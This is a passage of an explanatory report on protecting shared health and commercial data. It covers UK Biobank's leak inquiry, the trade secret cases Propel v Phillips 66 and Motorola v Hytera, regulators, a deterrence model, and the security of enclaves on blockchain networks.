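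UK Biobank suggested making no announcement before the minister spoke in Parliament on 23 April, and the government agreed, so many participants learned of the incident from the news. Individual emails began five days later, and letters went out from 1 May.

### The nine recommendations

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. Only some of them would help to uncover misuse.

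| Recommendation | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| 1. Report serious incidents to a board committee within 24 hours | A faster response, but no earlier discovery |
| 2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day | Participants hear from UK Biobank first |
| 3. Commission an outside review of system security | Mainly concerns hackers, who played no part in this incident |
| 4. Review access procedures, monitoring and sanctions | Could show which checks exist only on paper |
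| 5. Create a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data | The most direct attempt to rely less on informants |
| 6. Confirm and audit the deletion of downloaded data | Should find some of the old copies |
| 7. Check everything that leaves the platform | Prevents many thefts and leaves a record of attempts |
| 8. Commission research on the risk of re-identification | Helps to judge how harmful a leak is |
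| 9. Reconsider how much risk the board will accept | Indirect |

The seventh will probably do the most good. But the committee goes too far when it says that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once a checking system is in place. A determined insider could photograph the screen or disguise records as statistics, much as a malicious algorithm could hide patient records in an accuracy report. A checker is still a large improvement because it makes taking half a million records at once much harder.

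### Was the inquiry thorough enough?

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* argues that the report is neither comprehensive nor forensic. The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and no other staff. Its secretary was UK Biobank's own general counsel. medConfidential also objects that the review left out more than 500 other exposures of participants' data, as well as a case at Yale University that the minister had mentioned in Parliament, and that the report contains no analysis of who had used the download function and for which data.

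The complaint about interviews is fair. Junior staff often know which controls nobody uses, so an inquiry into undetected misuse should have tried to interview them. The committee was also not independent, since all five members sat on UK Biobank's board or committees. The complaint about scope is partly right. The terms of reference confined the committee to the Xianyu listings, though they did not expressly exclude other leaks. The report discusses accidental exposures and old downloads at some length, but it doesn't count the exposures or investigate any of them individually. medConfidential's later *reply to smc exchange* (2026) asserts that the data have "all leaked". The public evidence does not establish that, because a seller's offer of 500,000 records does not prove that he had them all.

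Several senior scientists defended the report in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, though they were not answering medConfidential directly. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses the data, praised the committee for examining the whole chain of events and admitting delays. John Danesh, who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, called the report a serious response and warned that tighter restrictions would slow medical research. Their point about openness is good, since most of the evidence against UK Biobank in this case comes from its own report. None of them explained how the committee could have verified the hospitals' accounts.

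### The regulators and the reopening

UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. According to UK Biobank, the regulator's criminal investigators are separately examining whether an outsider committed an offence. The regulator does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics, is also investigating.

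UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and told researchers to expect it back in early May. A later announcement, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), set out a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download anything. Staff would then check a limited number of exports by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027.

Institutions will regain access only if they have completed their training and annual reports and confirmed the deletion of data from finished projects. This may well achieve more than audits would, because an institution that wants to keep working with the data has a strong reason to reply. But it puts no pressure on an institution that has already taken what it needs, and a confirmation does not prove that the data was deleted.

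UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds two conditions for reopening: outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, and the public bodies that supply health records must approve. The platform was still closed in mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the approvals. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, promises an update on the "staged reopening" but gives no date for it.

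## What can courts and regulators do about proven misuse?

UK Biobank could ban four hospitals without going to court, but a ban brings in no money and leaves the data where they are. A court can order a participant to stop, to compensate the other side, to hand over its profits and sometimes to pay a punitive sum as well. Collecting the money is much harder than winning the order. In two American cases, claimants won judgments of more than $600 million each against companies that had used a competitor's or a partner's secrets to build their businesses. One claimant appears to have received nothing eight years after the misuse. The other had received little more than a third of its judgment 18 years after the theft.

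### What a court or regulator can order

| Remedy | Effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency injunction | Forbids a use or disclosure, sometimes within a day | A good case, and harm that money would not repair |
| Compensation | Pays for the claimant's loss | Proof of the loss and its cause |
| Surrender of profits | Takes what the wrongdoer gained | Usually a trade secret claim |
| Punitive award | In the US, adds up to twice the other damages | Wilful and malicious misuse of a trade secret |
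| Criminal sentence | Fines, probation or prison | A willing prosecutor, and proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Regulatory order | Deletion, a ban on using the data, sometimes a fine | A breach of statute, usually about personal data |

An emergency injunction is the only one of these measures that comes quickly. If the hospital learned that the company was about to publish patient records, a judge could forbid it the same day, even before hearing the company. The hospital would normally have to promise or deposit money to cover the company's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. It would also have to tell the judge exactly what must stop, because an order not to publish a particular file is easy to enforce, but an order not to benefit from what the company learned is close to useless.

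Punitive damages are largely an American remedy. EU trade secret law lets courts consider the wrongdoer's unfair profits when setting damages, but those damages are not meant to punish.

### Suing on the contract or on the secret

To win a claim for breach of the data use agreement, the hospital has to show that the agreement was binding, that it met its own obligations, that the company broke a term and that the breach caused a loss. It does not have to show that the company intended harm. Proving the loss is the difficult part, because it may be small or hard to measure even when the company gained a great deal. Courts rarely make a party hand over its profits for breach of contract alone. The House of Lords did so in 2000 against George Blake, a British spy who had published his memoirs, but stressed that the case was exceptional.

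Trade secret law is more generous on this point but asks for more at the start. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the US federal law of 2016, and similar state laws, the claimant must prove that:

- the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out;
- the claimant took reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
- the defendant obtained it by improper means, or used or disclosed it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that this broke a duty.

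A defendant can be liable without having signed anything. For example, an insurer that receives the accuracy report from the company may be liable to the hospital if it knew that the company had no right to pass the report on.

The company's algorithm fits this definition well. The hospital's records might fit as a collection that competitors lack, but a patient's interest in privacy is not a trade secret, so the patient would have to rely on other laws.

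A claimant must also describe its secret precisely enough for the other side to answer. American courts are still working out how early it must do so. *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm WilmerHale, covers two appeals on the subject. In one, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a judge had wrongly struck out alleged secrets before any exchange of evidence. The fingerprint of a file that entered an enclave can prove which version of the algorithm the company supplied, but not which ideas in that version were secret.

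Working out a secret from a product on open sale is generally lawful, and the outcome of a case can depend on who has to prove that this was possible. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power and ordered a new trial. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove that somebody could have discovered the secrets lawfully. A company that accuses the hospital of copying its algorithm should therefore expect to bear the burden of proof on this point. The sample contract's ban on reconstructing the algorithm would help, because reconstruction would then be a breach even if the law otherwise allowed it.

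### An enclave as evidence of care

To claim that its records were secret, a hospital must show that it took reasonable measures to protect them. If it used an enclave, it can show the judge the agreed measurement, the signed attestation reports and the rule that released the decryption key to only one program. This is unusually good evidence because it does not depend on an employee's memory of who had the password.

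The law requires only reasonable measures, so a successful attack on the processor would not by itself defeat the claim. But a defendant could fairly argue that the hospital's measures were unreasonable if it had accepted attestation from a processor with a published flaw, or had never raised the minimum firmware version in its checking software. The enclave is also no evidence that the hospital protected the report after it left the enclave. If the hospital kept the report in a folder open to all its staff, the court would consider that in deciding whether its measures were reasonable.

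These points extend ordinary trade secret law. Neither of the large cases that follow involved a data clean room or an enclave, and it is unclear whether any court has decided a case that did.

### Propel Fuels and the reused spreadsheets

Propel Fuels is a small Californian company that sells renewable diesel and an ethanol fuel called E85. In 2017 Phillips 66, a large American oil company, became interested in buying it. Judge Michael Markman's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (Superior Court of California, County of Alameda, 2025) describes what happened next.

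Phillips 66 and Propel signed a non-disclosure agreement on 25 September 2017. In March 2018 Phillips 66 bid $40 million, plus $25 million for Propel's managers if the business met certain targets, and Propel agreed not to negotiate with anyone else. While inspecting the business, Phillips 66's staff accessed Propel's online data store more than 6,300 times and downloaded 2,768 records.

On 7 June, Nick Dombalis, the executive supervising the purchase, wrote to his superior that Phillips 66 did not need the Propel brand. On 27 June he told Propel that the deal was only waiting for the chairman. Phillips 66 broke off the talks on Friday 24 August. The following Monday, it notified California's regulators that it planned to enter the renewable fuel market itself.

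The team that had studied Propel then built the competing business. Many companies would have used a "clean team" of people who had not seen the other side's secrets, and Phillips 66's executives knew of the practice. Instead, they told an employee to remove Propel's information from the financial models, but the spreadsheet he sent to Dombalis on 13 September still contained figures from Propel.

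Judge Markman does not explain how Propel first came to suspect misuse. Propel almost certainly noticed the new competitor, because by February 2019 Phillips 66 was switching its own diesel sales to renewable diesel. Propel sued in February 2022, about three and a half years after the talks ended. In California, a trade secret claim expires three years after the claimant discovers the misuse or should have discovered it, so a company that ignores warning signs can lose its claim.

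In October 2024 a jury found that Phillips 66 had misappropriated dozens of trade secrets and awarded Propel $604.9 million, the jury's estimate of what Phillips 66 had gained. The award was more than nine times the $65 million that Propel and its managers could have received from the sale, and Propel did not try to calculate its total loss at trial. The right to claim the other side's gain can be worth far more to a small participant facing a large one than compensation for its own loss.

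The jury also found the misuse wilful and malicious, so the judge could add up to $1.2 billion. He added $195 million, three times the value of the failed deal, and called Phillips 66's conduct "reprehensible". With interest, the final judgment of 5 August 2025 came to $833 million, according to Phillips 66's *Contingencies and Commitments* (2026), a note in its annual report.

Propel does not appear to have received any of it. The judge suspended collection, and Phillips 66, which denies wrongdoing, appealed in November 2025. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled. At the end of 2025, Phillips 66 still carried the whole debt in its accounts, by then $867 million. Simple interest of 10 per cent adds about $83 million a year, which would bring the debt to about $916 million in August 2026 and $944 million in early December.

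It could still reduce the award to nothing. Besides Comet's verdict, appeal judges this year overturned a trade secret victory for Insulet, a maker of wearable insulin pumps, as Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports.

### Why the agreement did not limit the award

The non-disclosure agreement barred both sides from claiming punitive damages or lost profits. Phillips 66 argued that this ruled out the extra $195 million. While the question was pending, California's Supreme Court decided in another case that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Phillips 66 conceded that the decision defeated its main argument.

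The Superior Court gave another reason, which matters for anyone drafting a data use agreement. The clause seemed to limit claims for breach of the agreement, but Propel had sued only for misappropriation of trade secrets. It used the agreement as evidence that Phillips 66 had a duty to keep the information confidential.

A liability cap between the hospital and the company might therefore fail in California if the misuse was deliberate, regardless of the cap's wording. The result could differ elsewhere, such as in England, where courts are more willing to enforce a clearly worded limit even for a deliberate breach, though not for a party's own fraud. Participants should state in the contract whether a cap covers trade secret claims.

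### Getting hold of the other side's documents

Propel could hardly have proved its case from its own files, because the most damaging evidence was in Phillips 66's emails and spreadsheets. A claimant normally obtains such records through compulsory disclosure, called "discovery" in the United States. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side has to search for relevant documents and hand them over, and its employees have to answer questions under oath. A judge can punish a party that deliberately destroys evidence, for example by telling the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

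WilmerHale points out that a party cannot refuse to hand over documents simply because they contain trade secrets. The judge usually limits who may read them, often to outside lawyers and experts.

In the heart failure example, disclosure could show whether the company's engineers used the accuracy report to retune the algorithm. The company's records might include a version history, training runs dated soon after the report arrived, and messages about which patients the algorithm had got wrong. The Propel case is a useful model for combining such evidence. The data store's log proved only that Phillips 66's staff had read a great deal, which they were entitled to do, but the emails and reused figures helped to show what they had done with the information.

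However, the hospital cannot start with disclosure, because an American court will dismiss a lawsuit that does not set out facts making the claim plausible. The hospital would need something more specific than a general suspicion, such as a new version of the algorithm that suddenly did much better on exactly the kinds of patient in the report.

A party's access to evidence also depends on where the case is heard. In much of continental Europe, a party must usually identify the particular documents it wants, which is difficult if it has never seen them. A European hospital suing at home can ask a US federal court to order disclosure from a company in the United States, but the judge may refuse.

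### Motorola's long pursuit of Hytera

Hytera, a radio manufacturer in Shenzhen, spent three years trying to develop digital two-way radios without producing a working prototype. In 2007 its chief executive recruited an engineer from Motorola's office in Malaysia, promising him shares that were later worth $2.5 million. Two more Motorola engineers followed. They took more than 10,000 technical documents with them, and one was secretly on both companies' payrolls while downloading files. Between 2010 and 2014 Hytera released radios that worked just like Motorola's. This history comes from Judge Martha Pacold's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

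In her account of the theft, she does not say what first alerted Motorola, which sued in March 2017, almost nine years after the downloads. The proof was very strong once Motorola's experts could compare the two companies' code. Small programming errors in Motorola's software appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's and revealed the copying, as fictitious patients planted in a hospital's records would. More than 1,600 of the stolen documents were still in Hytera's databases at the time of the trial.

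In February 2020, after a trial of three and a half months, the jury took about two hours to award Motorola the full $764.6 million it had asked for. The trial judge reduced this to $543.7 million. Interest, costs and lawyers' fees brought the total to $631.6 million.

In 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld $407.4 million of the award under trade secret law. According to Urgent Communications' *Federal appeals court reduces Hytera payment to Motorola Solutions, permanent-injunction consideration*, this consists of $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages, the maximum of twice the compensation. The court told the trial judge to reduce the remaining $136.3 million, awarded for copyright infringement, but she had not set the new figure by July 2026.

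The appeal also made it easier to claim a wrongdoer's profits. According to Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* (2024), the claimant has to show only the revenue from the offending products, and the defendant must then prove any deductions, as in copyright cases. Hytera's sales outside the United States also counted. Hytera (2025) petitioned the US Supreme Court, questioning whether private claims under the federal act can cover conduct abroad, but the court declined to hear the case.

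### Winning did not stop the sales

Four days after the verdict, Motorola asked for an order to stop Hytera selling the radios. Ten months later the judge refused a permanent injunction, mainly because a worldwide ban could cause difficulties during the pandemic. Instead, he made Hytera pay for its continued use of the secrets, at $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, a device that relays radio signals.

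Hytera then failed to pay about $49 million that the order required, according to the same court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The court held Hytera in contempt that August, and Hytera made its first royalty payment only after that, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera continues to use stolen trade secrets*.

Meanwhile, Hytera had launched a new line, the H-Series. Hytera said its engineers had redesigned the radios from the ground up "in a clean room", meaning without access to the original technology. In August 2025 Judge Pacold found that the new radios had the same basic foundation as the old ones and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera appealed, and at the hearing in July 2026 the judges seemed unsure that she was right, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. They do not appear to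 have decided yet.

Hytera had also asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that the H-Series did not infringe Motorola's rights. It argued that it was not improper to seek a ruling in its home country. Motorola replied that it could not trust the court to protect any trade secrets it would have to show in its defence, Courthouse News reported. This is a problem for a claimant abroad, which may have to disclose more of a secret to prove that someone stole it.

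Judge Pacold ordered Hytera to drop the Chinese case. When it did not fully comply, her *Order for Contempt Sanctions* (2024) imposed penalties including a fine of $1 million a day and a worldwide ban on selling its two-way radios. Hytera obtained the Chinese court's permission to withdraw, and the Seventh Circuit suspended the sanctions the same month, according to IP Update's *Back in the USA*. The threat to its sales made Hytera act within weeks, after four years in which the verdict had not made it pay.

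### What Hytera has paid

The latest figures come from Motorola Solutions (2026), in a quarterly report to investors.

| Debt | Amount | Paid by 4 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil judgment, with interest, costs and fees | $631.6 million, less a reduction still to come | $232 million |
| Royalties on the older radios | Depends on sales since July 2019 | $61 million |
| Royalties on the H-Series | About $116 million, under appeal | None listed |
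| Criminal fine, owed to the US government | $50 million | Not yet due |

The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2026) puts the recovery at nearly half of the original award. That figure is too high because it includes royalties on later sales. Hytera has paid about 37 per cent of the $631.6 million, and part of that came from the bankruptcy of its American subsidiaries.

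Criminal law may help Motorola collect the rest of its civil judgment against Hytera. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and in March 2026 a judge sentenced it to five years of probation. As a condition of probation, Hytera must pay Motorola $100 million in 2026 and another $100 million each year until it has settled the judgment. If it misses a payment, it risks a new sentence as well as more hearings over the civil debt.

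The sentence did not give Motorola any extra money. *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* (Bott, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for more than $290 million in restitution. The judge put Motorola's lost profits at $214 million but held that Hytera's earlier payments already covered them. Motorola has appealed. Leaving aside the royalties and any further interest, Hytera will finish paying in 2029 or 2030 if it keeps to the schedule, more than 20 years after the engineers copied the files.

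Motorola had the resources to wait, but a startup with one algorithm probably would not. Hytera also had subsidiaries and customers to lose in the United States, and it risked prosecution there. A company with no business or assets in the claimant's country would be under far less pressure.

Not every country would have prosecuted. English law does not treat confidential information as property that someone can steal, a rule that goes back to a case about a student who read an exam paper in advance. It does, however, criminalise re-identifying people in de-identified data without the consent of the organisation responsible, which covers one of the hospital's main worries.

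### Regulators

A regulator can investigate even if neither participant wants to sue, and it can demand documents that patients would never get. It also doesn't have to show that anyone broke a contract.

In November 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that if disclosing data by another method would be unlawful, disclosing them through a clean room is unlawful too. They noted that many services give both parties full access to all the data by default, so a company that forgets to set limits may have shared everything. They also cited settlements with Snapchat and Zoom over exaggerated claims about privacy and encryption. A vendor that overstates its enclave's protections could face the same accusation.

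The post is a warning without the force of a rule, and none of the cases it cites involved a clean room. They included actions against the health services BetterHelp and GoodRx, which the agency accused of passing sensitive information to advertisers. The principle still seems right, because an enclave affects who can read data during a computation and has no bearing on whether the patients agreed to that computation.

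The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although some specific rules allow it to. Its orders can hurt a company more than a fine would. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A similar order would seriously threaten the company in the example, whose main asset is an algorithm. The FTC has little authority over non-profit hospitals, which answer to the health department for breaches of the federal privacy rule.

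European data protection authorities can order a company to erase data or stop using them, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state, but patients can claim compensation for financial loss and distress.

### What money cannot do

No court can make information secret again. Once a trade secret is public, people who learn it innocently may use it, and the owner has a claim only against whoever disclosed it. If only one competitor has the secret, a judge can order deletion or keep the competitor's product off the market for a period equal to the development time the theft saved. Such orders work better on files than on what people have already learned. Dombalis kept a file of Propel's information until he retired, and Hytera's engineers had worked with Motorola's designs for more than a decade before the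 jury's verdict.

The parties can do more about this before the work starts. Phillips 66 could have avoided much of the trouble by keeping the people who had studied Propel away from the new business. Similarly, the hospital could ask for a term in the data use agreement that bars anyone who reads the detailed accuracy report from working on the algorithm for the next year. The company might object to the cost, as Phillips 66 did.

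Even that would come too late for patients whose records had already leaked. They can't change a diagnosis the way they could change a stolen password, and an order to delete the records binds only the people the court can find.

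## How much of the protection comes from the law?

Motorola was still collecting its judgment 18 years after the theft, so it is reasonable to doubt that the threat of a lawsuit deters anyone. Perhaps the enclave and the fear of losing customers would work nearly as well without it. Nobody seems to have measured this, because misuse that was deterred can't be counted. A simple model from the economics of crime can at least show what the answer depends on. Some blockchain networks also offer a rough practical test, because they have run enclaves on the machines of anonymous strangers whom no court could find.

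### When does misuse pay?

According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, a person commits an offence if he expects to be better off than he would be by using his time and resources in some other way. Becker needed no special theory of criminal character, and he meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences. It also fits a company that is wondering whether to copy a hospital's records. If the company cares only about its average profit, misuse pays when

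*sG* − *c* > *p*(*qS* + *R*),

where

- *G* is what the company gains if the misuse succeeds, and *s* is the chance that it does;
- *c* is the cost of trying;
- *p* is the chance that the hospital discovers the misuse;
- *S* is the penalty, and *q* is the chance that a court imposes it and the hospital collects;
- *R* is the value of the future business that the company loses once its partners find out.

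The left side is the expected profit and the right side is the expected punishment. The earlier rule for fixed sums used a single probability for discovering the breach, proving it and collecting the money. Here *q* is separate because customers can leave without waiting for a court ruling.

In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, *G* = 10, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *S* = 40 and *R* = 15. The expected punishment is 0.2 × (0.5 × 40 + 15) = 7, of which courts account for 4 and lost business for 3. Without an enclave, the company can copy the records freely, so *s* = 1 and *c* = 0. Misuse is then profitable, because the company expects to gain 10 and lose 7. If an enclave is added, and each attack on it costs 0.5 and succeeds one time in five, the expected profit before punishment falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5, far below the expected punishment of 7.

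| Safeguards (invented numbers, $ millions) | Expected profit | Expected punishment | Does misuse pay? | It pays if *G* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and lost business, no enclave | 10 | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Enclave, courts and lost business | 1.5 | 7 | No | 37.5 |
| Enclave and lost business, no courts | 1.5 | 3 | No | 17.5 |
| Enclave and courts, no lost business | 1.5 | 4 | No | 22.5 |
| Enclave alone | 1.5 | 0 | Yes | 2.5 |

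In this example the enclave is essential, but it isn't enough without either courts or the threat of lost business. Courts change the outcome only when the company stands to gain between $17.5 million and $37.5 million. The fear of losing business is enough to deter it when the gain is smaller, and even courts don't deter it when the gain is larger.

The enclave also makes the courts more useful, so hardware and law are not simple substitutes, even in this crude model. Without an enclave, adding the threat of legal action to the threat of lost business raises the limit by $4 million, from $3 million to $7 million. With an enclave, it raises the limit by $20 million, because a company that expects its attempt to fail four times in five needs a prize five times as large to justify the same risk.

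The same punishment would not deter the company from stealing a very valuable secret. If *G* is 1,000, the expected profit is 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.5 = 199.5, while the punishment is still 7. Deterring the company by law alone would require a penalty of almost $2 billion, more than double the final judgment against Phillips 66. With the punishment unchanged, the enclave would have to hold against more than 99 per cent of attempts.

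### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the company risks punishment whether or not its attempt succeeds. If only successful attempts are discovered, the expected punishment falls to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, slightly less than the expected profit of 1.5, so misuse is profitable despite the enclave, the courts and the lost business. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* that punishing attempts is one way to make sanctions more likely. The data use agreement should therefore treat a failed attempt as a breach, and the clean room should keep a record of rejected programs and suspicious queries.

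The chance of discovery matters more than the size of the penalty. Doubling *p* raises the expected punishment from 7 to 14, but doubling *S* raises it only to 11, because the company's partners also have to learn of the misuse before they can leave. The difference is larger still for a company that likes to gamble, since Becker shows that such offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

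*p* is probably the weakest part of the legal backstop. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that contracts are mainly a matter for private lawsuits because the victim, such as a customer whose builder never turns up, usually knows who caused the harm. But a hospital may not know who copied its records, or even that anyone did.

If the company uses the accuracy report to retune its algorithm, *s* is 1 and *c* is close to zero, as if there were no enclave. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, the company expects to gain 10 and lose 0.7. The law is almost the only protection against this kind of misuse, but it does little good.

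The law's share of the protection is probably also larger than the table suggests, because setting *q* to zero removes the judgments but leaves *p* and *R* unchanged. In practice, legal duties to report breaches help victims discover misuse, and lawsuits bring out evidence, such as Phillips 66's emails, that can persuade other customers to leave. If the chance of discovery fell from 0.2 to 0.1 without courts, the expected loss of business would be 1.5, equal to the expected profit.

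Penalties also deter some participants poorly. A startup that is about to fail has no future business to lose and can't pay more than it owns. If it has $1 million left, its expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000, and the enclave is the only real obstacle. Delay weakens penalties for healthier companies too. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $40 million penalty paid after eight years is worth about $19 million today. An employee who steals for private gain may never think about the company's losses. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for prison sentences for such employees, because an individual's assets are often small compared with the harm he can do.

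Mistakes also weaken deterrence, whether courts or partners miss the guilty or punish the innocent. If they sometimes punish the innocent, good behaviour is no longer completely safe, and parties have less reason to behave well. UK Biobank may have punished an innocent party when it banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital.

The technical estimates are no more reliable than the legal ones. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) finds that very little research has tried to measure the security of enclaves in economic terms. It also explains why *c* is unstable. A physical attack costs money each time, but once someone has written software that breaks an enclave, unskilled people can download it and use it on machines they control. A participant who relies on an estimate of *s* or *c* should expect it to go out of date suddenly.

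### Enclaves run by strangers

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers (nodes) keep in agreement, with no single company in charge. Transactions on most blockchains are public, so some networks process confidential ones inside enclaves. Secret Network, for example, used to let anyone with a suitable Intel processor run a node.

Users of such a network have no contract with the operators of its nodes, and a court would not know whom to summon, so *q* is zero. *R* is also small, since operators who lose their reputation can return under a new name. Operators also have the machines in their own buildings. If *R* is zero, the condition for misuse becomes *sG* > *c*, and protection depends entirely on the hardware.

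The hardware had already failed once by 2022. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes flaws in Intel processors, disclosed that August, that let an operator extract Secret Network's master key and read every private transaction since the chain began. The network stopped registering new nodes on 5 October, eight weeks after the disclosure, but nobody could be sure that the key hadn't been taken before then. The chance of discovery was therefore close to zero, and so was the rest of the right side of the formula.

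In September 2025, researchers published WireTap, a physical attack on Intel's older enclaves, and TEE.fail followed in October. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works for a company building a permissionless TEE network, puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at under $1,000 and the time needed to obtain a signing key at under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and obtained the test network's master key. At that equipment cost, a skilled operator could profit from stealing a secret worth only a few thousand dollars.

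Secret Network assured users that their data and funds were safe and said a recent upgrade had reduced the danger, but it still gave up open membership. Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* explains that nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud can still join freely, while any other machine must be on an approved list. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already admitted only selected operators and required them to use approved clouds. Flashbots, the research organisation behind it, said this was why the attacks did not affect BuilderNet.

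Every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. This is fairly strong evidence that an enclave needs some protection beyond its hardware, because these networks had strong reasons to stay open if they could. It is weaker evidence that the protection must come from courts, because most of the networks added a known company with a reputation to lose, and their users still have no contract with that company.

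### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation shows which program is running and that the chip is genuine, but not where the chip is. An operator could run the enclave in a basement and claim that it was in a Google data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting such a false claim. It combines the chip maker's attestation with a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records which software a server started with. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so the TPM's signature ties the server to the provider.

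The obvious attack is to mix and match. The operator runs the enclave at home, rents an honest server in the cloud and passes every question for the TPM to that server. Both answers are genuine, but they come from different machines. In the stronger version of the design, for customers who rent a whole server, the defence works as follows:

1. When the server starts, Intel's hardware measures the hypervisor and other low-level software and stores the results in the TPM.
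2. A software TPM for the virtual machine creates a signing key. The hardware lets it use this key only while the stored measurements match the approved ones.
3. The enclave puts the key's fingerprint in its own attestation report, which the Intel processor signs.
4. The customer sends a random number to rule out old answers, then checks both signatures, the fingerprint, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

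A relayed answer contains the wrong key, so the fingerprint does not match. The provider's certificate shows which machine is answering, which the measurements alone cannot do because two servers with identical software produce identical values.

Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method is as good as an ideal enclave that can attest to its own location, even if the attacker controls all the software on the host. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and timed each step over 500 runs. Getting a signed statement took about 0.3 seconds from a software TPM and 0.55 from a hardware one. Intel's attestation took about 0.05 seconds on Google's virtual machine and 1.1 on their own server. The comparison took about 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the virtual machine, but the slower timings add up to nearly 2 seconds.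 Either is acceptable for a check that a customer makes once per session.

The tests measured speed, so the case for security depends on the proof and its assumptions. One assumption is that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made forgery possible. A thief with a stolen Intel key could perhaps write a false report that matched a genuine statement from a rented server. A newer Google service should make this harder. Every Intel processor's certificate contains an identifier, and Flashbots reports that customers can now look it up in a public registry to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how.

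Intel has proposed a more general scheme, in which any provider signs a statement that a particular processor is in its inventory. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that under both this scheme and the one in *Proof of Cloud*, a dishonest data centre could take a certified machine out of the building, and it would still pass the test until the certificate expired or the provider updated its records. An alliance of blockchain projects, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to check the hardware in person, which avoids relying on the provider's word but has to be done one processor at a time.

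All of these methods depend on the provider not attacking its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. In the model, these methods replace an operator whose *R* is near zero with one whose *R* is enormous. If, again with invented numbers, exposure would cost a cloud company $5 billion and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $250 million. That is easily enough to protect a secret worth $10 million, even if the attack is certain to succeed, but not one worth $1 billion.

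The argument is good for the company as a whole but weaker for a technician who could sell one customer's data and leave. A known provider is also easier for a government to compel. And part of the provider's *R* comes from the law, since business customers could sue and regulators could investigate if they learned of an attack. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that the parties in an ordinary cloud deployment usually either belong to one company or are bound by agreements "backed by legal recourse", and that simpler checks are enough there.

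### Deposits instead of damages

Blockchain networks also have a substitute for damages. An operator must deposit money in a program on the blockchain before taking part, and the program confiscates it if he misbehaves. Nobody has to find him or his bank account, so *q* can be close to 1. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) gives the usual rule for setting the amount, which is that corrupting the network should cost much more than the profit from doing so. This is Becker's condition with the deposit as the penalty.

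Confiscating a deposit requires proof that a program can check. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) explains that deposits can deter an operator from signing two conflicting statements, because the two signatures are the proof. Deposits do not work against misconduct that leaves no such evidence, such as quietly refusing to process somebody's transactions. Secretly copying data from an enclave also leaves no proof for the program to check, so *p* is zero and no deposit is large enough to deter it.

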